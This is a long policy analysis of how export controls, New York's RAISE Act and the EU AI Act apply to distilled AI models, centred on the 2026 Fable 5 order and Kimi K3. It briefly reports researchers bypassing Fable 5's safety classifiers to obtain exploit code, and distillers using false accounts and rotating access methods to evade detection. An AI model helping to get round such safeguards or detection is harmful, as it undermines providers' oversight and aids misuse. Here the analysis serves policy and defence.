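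The public argument was mainly about chips. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, Nvidia and AMD warned that countries facing limits might buy Chinese technology instead, and many governments objected to being sorted into tiers. Dropping 4E091 with the rest of the rule is therefore only weak evidence that officials thought controlling weights was a bad idea.

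The announcement didn't remove the control from the regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, whether Commerce should have submitted its press release to Congress as a rule. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the office found the decision not to enforce was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to report new rules to Congress, but the planned rescission was not yet ready for review. BIS had not submitted the press release. In mid-2026 the law firm Miller Chevalier (2026) noted that the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

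BIS finally rescinded the earlier rule in a new one, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, released in mid-November 2026 and due to take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November. The new rule states that the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

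The new rule controls chips according to who uses their computing power. Earlier rules restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that these companies could still rent such chips in data centres elsewhere, including in Southeast Asia. BIS now requires a licence when a party knows that covered hardware is going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and a company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

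The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's speed, summed over all the chips. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. BIS counts capacity at a single data centre or at several that share work. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit low, since the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export low-volume orders more than twice as large without a licence.

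National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre starts renting enough capacity to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs permission even for chips it already has. BIS will decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies that meet reporting requirements.

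A Chinese developer could do a lot of distillation without exceeding the limit. Assume that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed in training:

- computing power of 750 chips: 750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second
- one pass over 64 billion tokens with a model of V3's size: 1.4 × 10²² ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 47,000 seconds, or 13 hours
- pre-training V3 itself: 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 11 million seconds, or about four months

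These figures support Kyle Chan's view that limits on computing power hurt new flagship models most. The rule may still slow distillers when they move on to reinforcement learning.

### Whether selling a model's outputs falls under the new rule

No licence requirement applies to model outputs. The items that National Law Review lists are advanced chips, equipment containing them, and associated software and technology, but not model outputs or weights. It is less clear whether selling outputs to a Chinese company can create a licence requirement for the chips that produce them, since those chips are in a sense computing for that company.

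The ordinary meaning of "remote access" suggests that the rule doesn't cover API customers. According to WilmerHale, BIS doesn't define the term, but it generally refers to using the computing power of someone else's chips, typically by renting capacity. A company that rents chips can train its own model on them, but an API customer can't. In any case, the rule applies to hardware in data centres abroad, so it appears not to cover a provider that runs its model on chips in the United States.

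But some of the rule's language is broader, covering computing power provided "to or for" a listed-country company, directly or through an intermediary. According to WilmerHale, the requirements can apply when a data centre's permitted customer is training or "providing AI models" to an entity in a listed country. An American developer that runs Claude or GPT in a rented European data centre and sells API access to a Chinese company might fit that description, though "providing" a model could instead mean handing over a finished one.

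BIS exempts data centres that supply computing power only for software that ranks or suggests products and content, but the exemption excludes systems that generate new content. This could mean that BIS regards running a finished service for a Chinese company as a form of access, and that it deliberately kept chatbots under control. It could equally mean that a Chinese shopping site may rent chips to run its own recommendations but not its own chatbot. The second explanation involves only ordinary renting, so the exemption doesn't settle whether BIS treats running a finished service as access.

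Even on the broad reading, a distillation campaign might not reach the limit. If a model with 200 billion parameters produced the answers in the 45-day campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, generating the estimated 115 billion tokens would take about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. At a tenth of the chips' top speed, that would have kept about 120 H100s busy throughout the campaign. At 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert's highest guess, it would have taken about 740, just short of the limit. Both estimates leave out the computation needed to read the prompts, and are valid only if BIS would count the chips a customer kept busy, not the whole cluster on which the model runs.

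False accounts are a further difficulty because the requirement depends on what the exporter knows. Under the new rule, exporters have to find out whether a data centre checks who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale. National Law Review instead describes this as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. If BIS applied these checks to API sales, providers would have to find out who owns or controls the customers named on their accounts, which might expose some distillation campaigns.

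The new rule probably doesn't cover ordinary API sales, but BIS needs to clarify this. If BIS claimed that it did, its legal authority would be uncertain. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. It also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, even as applied to rented chips.

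Older rules may cover some sales of model outputs. In separate guidance, BIS warns of restrictions on Americans who provide a service knowing that it may help train AI models for companies based in China or other listed countries. The guidance cites a provision on military intelligence, so it probably doesn't apply to every Chinese chatbot. A provider that knowingly sold answers for training a military-intelligence model could still be at risk, whatever chips it used. A provider deceived by false accounts would have a strong defence, because it didn't know who the customer was or what the answers were for.

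## The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the release of Kimi K3

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted the use of hosted models, which it had deliberately not done in the Diffusion Rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. He withdrew the restriction on 30 June. On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and American officials soon accused the company of distilling Fable 5. The order probably had a purpose other than preventing distillation, but these events give some idea of what a control on hosted access can do against it.

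### The letter of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and used classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, to block anything resembling help with hacking. It gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and let only a few partners use it for defensive security work.

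Lutnick sent an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. He relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
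- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power. The second power covers a limited group of countries, but Lutnick required licences for foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

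### How the restriction ended

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the wording. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the more guarded version of the model. The government presumably made the exception for Mythos 5 because it knew who the customers were.

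Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of their "diversion risks", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. According to a National Law Review article, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions, and the government published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register.

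### Whether distillation was a reason

Lutnick wrote that the models might be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters, who also saw the letter, wrote in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right, since he could have cited the risk named in the regulation without giving facts to support it.

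Anthropic wrote the same day that it understood a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards to have prompted the order (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global (2026)). That phrase is broad enough to include distillation, but it's hardly evidence that he had it in mind.

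The only reported link between the order and distillation is indirect. One unnamed source told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China could then try to distil the model, but this seems to be the outlet's own remark, not the source's. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the account has a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

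The public evidence on the settlement also suggests that Commerce was mainly worried about hacking, and that distillation was at most a secondary reason for the order. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That classifier does not stop customers from collecting Fable 5's answers to maths problems or ordinary programming tasks. If distillation had been the main concern, Commerce would probably have demanded identity checks or limits on volume, but Anthropic mentions neither in its account of the settlement.

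### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Distillation may still matter to the order's legality. Under the export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country only if the technology is "released" to them. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Claude customers receive neither the weights nor the code.

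Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to argue that the possibility of distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay disagrees, comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that a machine can run. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make access equivalent to release.

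Copying has become easier than the comparison with object code suggests, since DeepSeek's distilled models needed very little extra compute. But a Claude customer also receives less than someone with object code, who has the whole working program. A distiller has only a collection of answers and has to supply another model to train on them. To treat access as release, Commerce would have to control the transfer of a capability, but the regulations define technology as information.

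Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has proposed a different theory under which individual answers could count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory fits distillation better, because a distiller collects answers. But Lutnick's letter covered the models and not their answers, and it didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help to develop. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

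### The accusation against Moonshot

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, and Moonshot promised to publish its weights by 27 July. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built models on "theft" and made his claim about watermarks. He was speaking about many Chinese models, so the claim doesn't show that K3 learned from Fable 5.

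The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Johnson (2026) observed in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge, writing that Moonshot had "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. They listed reinforcement learning, software engineering and maths among the abilities it had sought from American models.

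Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, some of them possibly in Thailand. If that is true, part of K3's improvement may have come from better hardware and a larger training run.

Soon after K3's release, users shared a screenshot in which the model called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the American research organisation Redwood Research, then published statistics showing that it did so in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but it doesn't show which Claude model wrote it. Anthropic had already traced 3.4 million exchanges with older Claude models to Moonshot, and some Claude text could have come from public websites.

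*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes experts who pointed to the lack of evidence for the claims, some of whom credited K3's technical innovations. The claims are harder to check because Moonshot hasn't disclosed the size of K3's training data or how it was collected, according to NVIDIA, which hosts the model.

Moonshot didn't answer Johnson's request for comment, but Randy Xia, a member of its team, reposted Kratsios's message with a reply. Xia noted that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days. He joked that this was a Guinness World Record. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

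### What eighteen days allow

Xia left out the first three days, when Fable 5 was available before Commerce's order. The combined calendar looks like this:

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | What Moonshot could have done with it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | available for about 3 days | collect answers |
| 12 to 30 June | switched off for about 18 days | train on answers collected earlier |
| 1 to 15 July | available for 15 days | collect more answers and train on them |
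| 16 July | available | Moonshot releases K3 |

Public access to Fable 5 therefore lasted about 18 days before K3's release. What follows is inference, because nobody has published the number or length of Moonshot's exchanges with the model. As a high estimate, suppose Moonshot matched the 640,000 exchanges a day that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's campaign, at 4,000 tokens each. K3 uses 16 of its 896 expert modules on each token, according to Financial Express' *What is Kimi K3?*, which implies at least 50 billion active parameters. Assume 100 billion:

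- exchanges: 640,000 × 18 ≈ 11.5 million
- tokens collected: 11.5 million × 4,000 = 46 billion
- compute for one training pass: 6 × 100 × 10⁹ × 46 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.8 × 10²² FLOP

The 750 H100 chips in the previous section's example could do that training in about 26 hours. Even the three days in June would have yielded 7.7 billion tokens at this rate, more than the 4.3 billion DeepSeek used for its six student models. So Moonshot had enough time to collect a useful amount of data.

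Moonshot did not have enough time to base K3's pre-training on Fable 5 outputs. The 46 billion tokens are only 0.3% of the number DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, a much smaller model. Moonshot must also have designed K3 and done most of its pre-training before Fable 5 was publicly available. If Moonshot used any Fable 5 data, it probably did so in post-training.

Even in that case the timing is tight, because the long stage of reinforcement learning usually comes after training on a teacher's answers. Moonshot would have had nearly five weeks for that stage if it collected the answers before the shutdown on 12 June, but at most two weeks, including time for testing, if it collected them in July. Moonshot could also have used Fable 5 late in training to grade K3's attempts, as in the experiment by Hong and colleagues. That would fit the agencies' mention of reinforcement learning.

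Xia's reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot added some Fable 5 data to a nearly complete model. Moonshot could also have had earlier access to Mythos, but Semafor couldn't establish which organisation was involved in the suspected breach. Older Claude models are a simpler explanation for most of the Claude text in K3, since Moonshot had many months to collect their output.

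### How close K3 came to Fable 5

Moonshot said that K3 trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Independent results at launch varied by subject. The testing company Vals AI ranked K3 second, behind Fable 5 but ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, while Artificial Analysis put it level with the slightly older GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* (2026)). K3 came first in a comparison of web interfaces judged by users.

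The gap was much wider in cybersecurity. The British and American government testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after K3's release. They had each model try to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. The text of the assessment doesn't give separate figures for Fable 5. The table adds a test of professional work in 44 occupations, for which Financial Express gives both models' scores.

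| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval-AA v2) | 1,687 points | Fable 5: 1,815 |
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | most cyber-capable models: 20 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | step 17 of 32 | most cyber-capable US models: step 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | two best models: 6 and 7 of 10 |

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that K3's weakness in cybersecurity and maths may be a sign of distillation. This is plausible for cybersecurity, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a distiller would have learned little about hacking from Fable 5 itself. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had concentrated on ordinary coding. The maths result is harder to explain this way, since Anthropic's cybersecurity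 classifiers aren't meant to block maths and the agencies say Moonshot targeted American models' mathematical ability. Either Moonshot collected too few maths answers or the answers didn't help enough.

Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on AI, thinks K3 is at least four months behind the best closed models and probably about six. In *On Kimi K3*, he argues that distillation from Claude, probably including Fable, clearly explains some of K3's performance but far from all of it, and he attributes many of the gains to the model's size. He adds that a preliminary, unofficial estimate of K3's score on Epoch AI's index of general capability falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If Fable 5 had transformed K3, the score would probably be above that trend. Fable 5 could still have had a smaller effect, though, and earlier models on the trend may have been distilled too.

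### What the order cost and what it could stop

Anthropic said the order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Lawful customers, including Americans whom the order didn't concern, lost Fable 5 for 18 days without notice. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to reverse the order. When the model returned, the new classifier also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. At a G7 meeting in June, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could switch off AI overnight, this would hurt the economies building on it and the American companies selling it. Moonshot could offer Fable 5's customers a model whose weights they could download and keep.

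The shutdown stopped anyone from collecting new answers from Fable 5 through its public service. It covered 18 of the 37 days Moonshot might otherwise have had between the releases of Fable 5 and K3. At the rate assumed above, that would have prevented 11.5 million exchanges. But Moonshot could keep training on anything it had already collected, and Opus 4.8 was still available as a teacher. Since a somewhat weaker teacher can be nearly as useful, losing Fable 5 alone may not have slowed a distiller much.

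These effects came from Anthropic's decision to shut out everyone, and a company can't keep doing that with a product it wants to sell. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners, honest ones would have lost access first. Chinese developers were already barred from Claude, and a distiller willing to evade that ban with a false account can also use one to pose as an American. The licence requirement would have made Anthropic responsible for detecting such accounts without giving it a better way to do so.

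## New York's distillation clause, enacted in 2025 and removed in 2026

For a short time, a New York law specifically covered distilled models, which neither of the federal controls did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025, and its definition of a "frontier model" included some models distilled from frontier models. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that removed this clause. Any legislature that wants to regulate distilled models has to make the same choices about cost, size and method that New York made in its wording.

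### The definition

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. When Bores introduced it, *NY State has a new frontier model bill*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, called the bill's coverage of distillation the biggest difference from earlier bills like California's SB 1047. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

The text that Hochul signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), gave two ways for a model to count as frontier:

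- Paragraph (a), the compute test, covered "an artificial intelligence model trained using greater than 10²⁶ computational operations" whose compute cost "exceeds one hundred million dollars".
- Paragraph (b), the distillation clause, covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model as defined in paragraph (a)" if the new model's own compute cost "exceeds five million dollars".

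The law defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, "to train a smaller artificial intelligence model with similar or equivalent capabilities". It defined compute cost as the price of the compute used in a model's "final training run", based on average published US cloud prices and "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training".

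The clause applied only when the teacher itself passed the compute test, so it did not cover a student distilled from another student. It also did not cover any of R1's six students, because R1 took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

In the New York State Senate's first print of the bill, from March 2025, the distillation clause had no $5 million minimum. A large company's student model would have counted as a frontier model even if it cost only a few thousand dollars to train. The first print also counted the compute used in training a model, not just in the final run. Legislators narrowed both provisions before they passed the bill in June.

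### Four students of one teacher

Suppose a closed teacher has a trillion parameters and took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. To estimate costs, assume the same H100 speed as in the remote-access example and a rent of $2 per chip-hour:

- operations per dollar: 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 ÷ 2 = 7.2 × 10¹⁷
- operations for $5 million: 3.6 × 10²⁴
- cost of 10²⁶ operations: about $139 million

The teacher therefore cost about $280 million and passes the compute test. These prices are rough estimates. DeepSeek's reported cost for V3 implies that $5 million buys about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

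| Student | Operations, including pre-training | Cost | Frontier model under the signed Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap: 14 billion parameters | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | $2.1 million | no, it cost too little |
| Expensive: 100 billion parameters | 9 × 10²⁴ | $12.5 million | yes, if its capabilities are similar and pre-training counts |
| As large as the teacher: a trillion parameters | 9 × 10²⁵ | $125 million | no, it isn't smaller than the teacher |
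| Teacher used only as judge: 100 billion parameters | over 9 × 10²⁴ | over $12.5 million | probably not, the method isn't supervised learning |

The cheap student is an open-weight Qwen model trained on 64 billion tokens of the teacher's answers, the amount estimated earlier for the three campaigns against Claude. Training on those answers costs about $7,500, and nearly all the rest of the student's compute cost is Alibaba's pre-training. The money the student's maker paid for the answers doesn't count, because it didn't buy compute for the student's training run.

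Whether the clause covers the expensive student depends on what "final training run" means. If it means the run that produced the finished model, as opposed to earlier experiments, it includes pre-training. But *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, described the clause as applying to a developer that spent at least $5 million to distil a frontier model's capabilities into a smaller one. If only the distillation stage counts, the expensive student's pass over 64 billion tokens would cost about $53,000. Spending $5 million on that stage would take six trillion tokens of the teacher's text, more than 90 times as many, so the clause would cover hardly any student trained on purchased answers.

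The student as large as its teacher cost 25 times the clause's minimum, but the clause didn't cover it because the Act defined distillation as training a smaller model. It also didn't meet the compute test, since it used slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Act didn't explain how to measure size. Kimi K3, for example, uses only a small share of its parameters on each token, so whether it is smaller than a closed teacher could depend on whether one counts all its parameters or only those used on each token.

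The clause didn't cover the last student because the technique had to be "supervised". In supervised learning, a model trains on examples of what it should produce. In the marking scheme of Hong and colleagues, the student instead learns through reinforcement learning from the teacher's marks, which are certainly "output" but don't meet this second requirement. The attorney general could have argued that marking is a form of supervision, though that isn't the usual technical meaning. Many developers couldn't have avoided the clause this way, since they train on a teacher's answers before reinforcement learning begins.

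### Who had to comply

The law imposed duties only on a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training them. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol, keep records of its tests and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people through a weapon or a crime the model committed autonomously. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

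A maker whose only frontier model was the expensive student had spent $12.5 million and had no duties. It would have needed nine such models to have any. According to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, the clause was meant to keep a company like DeepSeek subject to New York's rules. But at V3's reported cost, DeepSeek would have needed 18 models to be covered, each distilled from a teacher that passed the compute test. The clause would not have covered DeepSeek unless the company had spent much more than it reported.

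Industry critics made the clause sound broader than it was. It did not apply to a start-up that had spent less than $100 million on frontier models, but the AI Alliance, which campaigns for open-source AI, wrote that the Act bound developers who spent more than $5 million on a distilled model. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* warned that the $5 million figure brought in a wider range of companies than the headline threshold suggested.

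The clause was better suited to frontier companies' own small models. A company that trained the $280 million teacher, kept it secret and sold the $12.5 million student would have been a large developer, with the same duties for both models. That would have closed the loophole of the unreleased teacher, at least for students that cost more than $5 million. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, reports estimates by OpenAI's model o3-pro that probably no existing distilled model had cost that much, and that future ones that did would come mostly from the companies that train frontier models. A chatbot's estimates are weak evidence, but the $100 million test also suggests that the clause would have applied mainly to those companies.

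The Act treated a distiller differently from someone who had stolen a model's weights. A thief who had trained no models was not a large developer, because only a person who acquired full intellectual property rights in a model took over its developer's duties.

The signed Act also gave the teacher model's developer some responsibility for distillation. The developer's protocol had to describe how it tested whether others could use the model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The developer also had to report "unauthorized use of a frontier model" within 72 hours if the incident was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Collecting answers through fraudulent accounts is plausibly unauthorised use. But for MiniMax's campaign to meet this reporting rule, Anthropic would have needed to show that requests for coding help increased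 the risk of critical harm.

### What a student's maker had to know

The developer of a student model couldn't tell whether the clause applied without knowing whether the teacher's training had exceeded 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs. The teacher's developer would know, but the Act didn't require it to tell anyone else. The bill's first print would have required large developers to report their total compute costs to the attorney general, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Someone who trained a student on a public collection of answers might not know which model had written them. The clause made no exception for developers who honestly didn't know, and it set no minimum for how much of the teacher's text a student had to use.

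The phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" was just as hard to apply. The Act didn't specify a test or an acceptable margin of difference. Kimi K3 came close to Claude Fable 5 on professional work but fell far behind the most cyber-capable models at hacking. If K3 was distilled from one of those models, a lawyer could argue that the two were similar or that they weren't, depending on the test. The Act's focus on weapons and autonomous crime might have favoured tests of dangerous abilities, but the definition referred to capabilities in general. Because the definition of distillation required similar capabilities, the maker of a weaker student model could claim not to have distilled anything.

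Enforcement abroad would have been even harder. The law firm Burgher Gray points out in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that the attorney general has no practical way to obtain records or collect penalties from a Chinese developer that has no US presence, even if New Yorkers can use its model.

### How the clause disappeared

New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the next session. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes reports that Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's frontier AI law, SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that her first proposal was nearly identical to SB 53, and Transformer reported that the proposal omitted the distillation clause. Legislators won back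 some provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but not the distillation clause.

Hochul gave only a general reason for the changes. Her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), criticised the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The industry group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), welcomed alignment with California as a way to reduce differences between state laws. Neither statement mentions distillation, nor do the legislative findings in the amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

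Neither the amendment nor the published statements about it include a reason for dropping the clause. The most likely explanation is that Hochul started from California's text, which had no such clause. Her complaint about specificity would fit the undefined standard of "similar or equivalent capabilities", but there is no record of her making that connection. One of Transformer's unnamed sources objected, "They just let China off the hook." However, the $100 million test makes it doubtful that the clause would have covered DeepSeek.

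The Act as signed was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. The amendment, signed eight days later, postponed the effective date to 1 January 2027. The distillation clause may therefore have been formally in force for about a week.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that the amended Act copies SB 53 directly in many places. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) sets out the remaining differences.

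| | RAISE Act as signed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | over 10²⁶ operations | over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | over $100 million spent on training frontier models | frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
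| Ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | yes | no | no |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

### What covers a distilled model from January 2027

New York will judge a distilled model by its own training compute, unless a federal law or a court ruling displaces the Act first. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that a developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It probably includes pre-training by another company, such as Alibaba's pre-training of Qwen if the student is based on Qwen. Training on a teacher's answers and reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge both add to the total. The teacher's own training doesn't count, because the student's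 developer modifies the student's base model, not the teacher.

On the figures above, none of the four students exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The one as large as its teacher comes closest, and would exceed the threshold with slightly more than 10²⁵ additional operations. Its maker would then have to publish a transparency report when deploying the model and report critical safety incidents. If the maker had over $500 million in annual revenue, it would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. These duties would apply whether or not the maker had used a teacher.

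A company that only uses someone else's model through an API is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Buying a model's outputs therefore creates no duties under the Act. The amendment also removed the duty to test whether a model could help create another model, and it removed unauthorised use from the list of reportable incidents. Unauthorised access to the weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury.

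The amended Act still partly covers a company that keeps its teacher model secret. Large frontier developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of frontier models to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, normally every three months. Internal use includes generating training data with a teacher model. But the company can sell a student model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations without a transparency report for that model.

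The office can adopt rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements. For example, it might ask frontier developers to disclose distillation campaigns against their models. It probably can't extend the Act to smaller student models, because the statute sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Starting in 2028, the office can recommend changes to the law in its annual report, but only the legislature could restore a distillation clause.

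## The EU AI Act: whose compute counts for a distilled model

The EU's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's, so more distilled models come close to it. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, says a distilled model's developers must count the operations used to generate private training data with a teacher model, but not the far larger number used to train the teacher.

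### What happens above 10²⁵ operations

The Act has rules for "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The provider is the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, through an API or as a download, wherever the company is based. It must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties.

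Article 51 creates a stricter class for models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the weights. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft by the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. The power to impose fines took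 effect on 2 August 2026.

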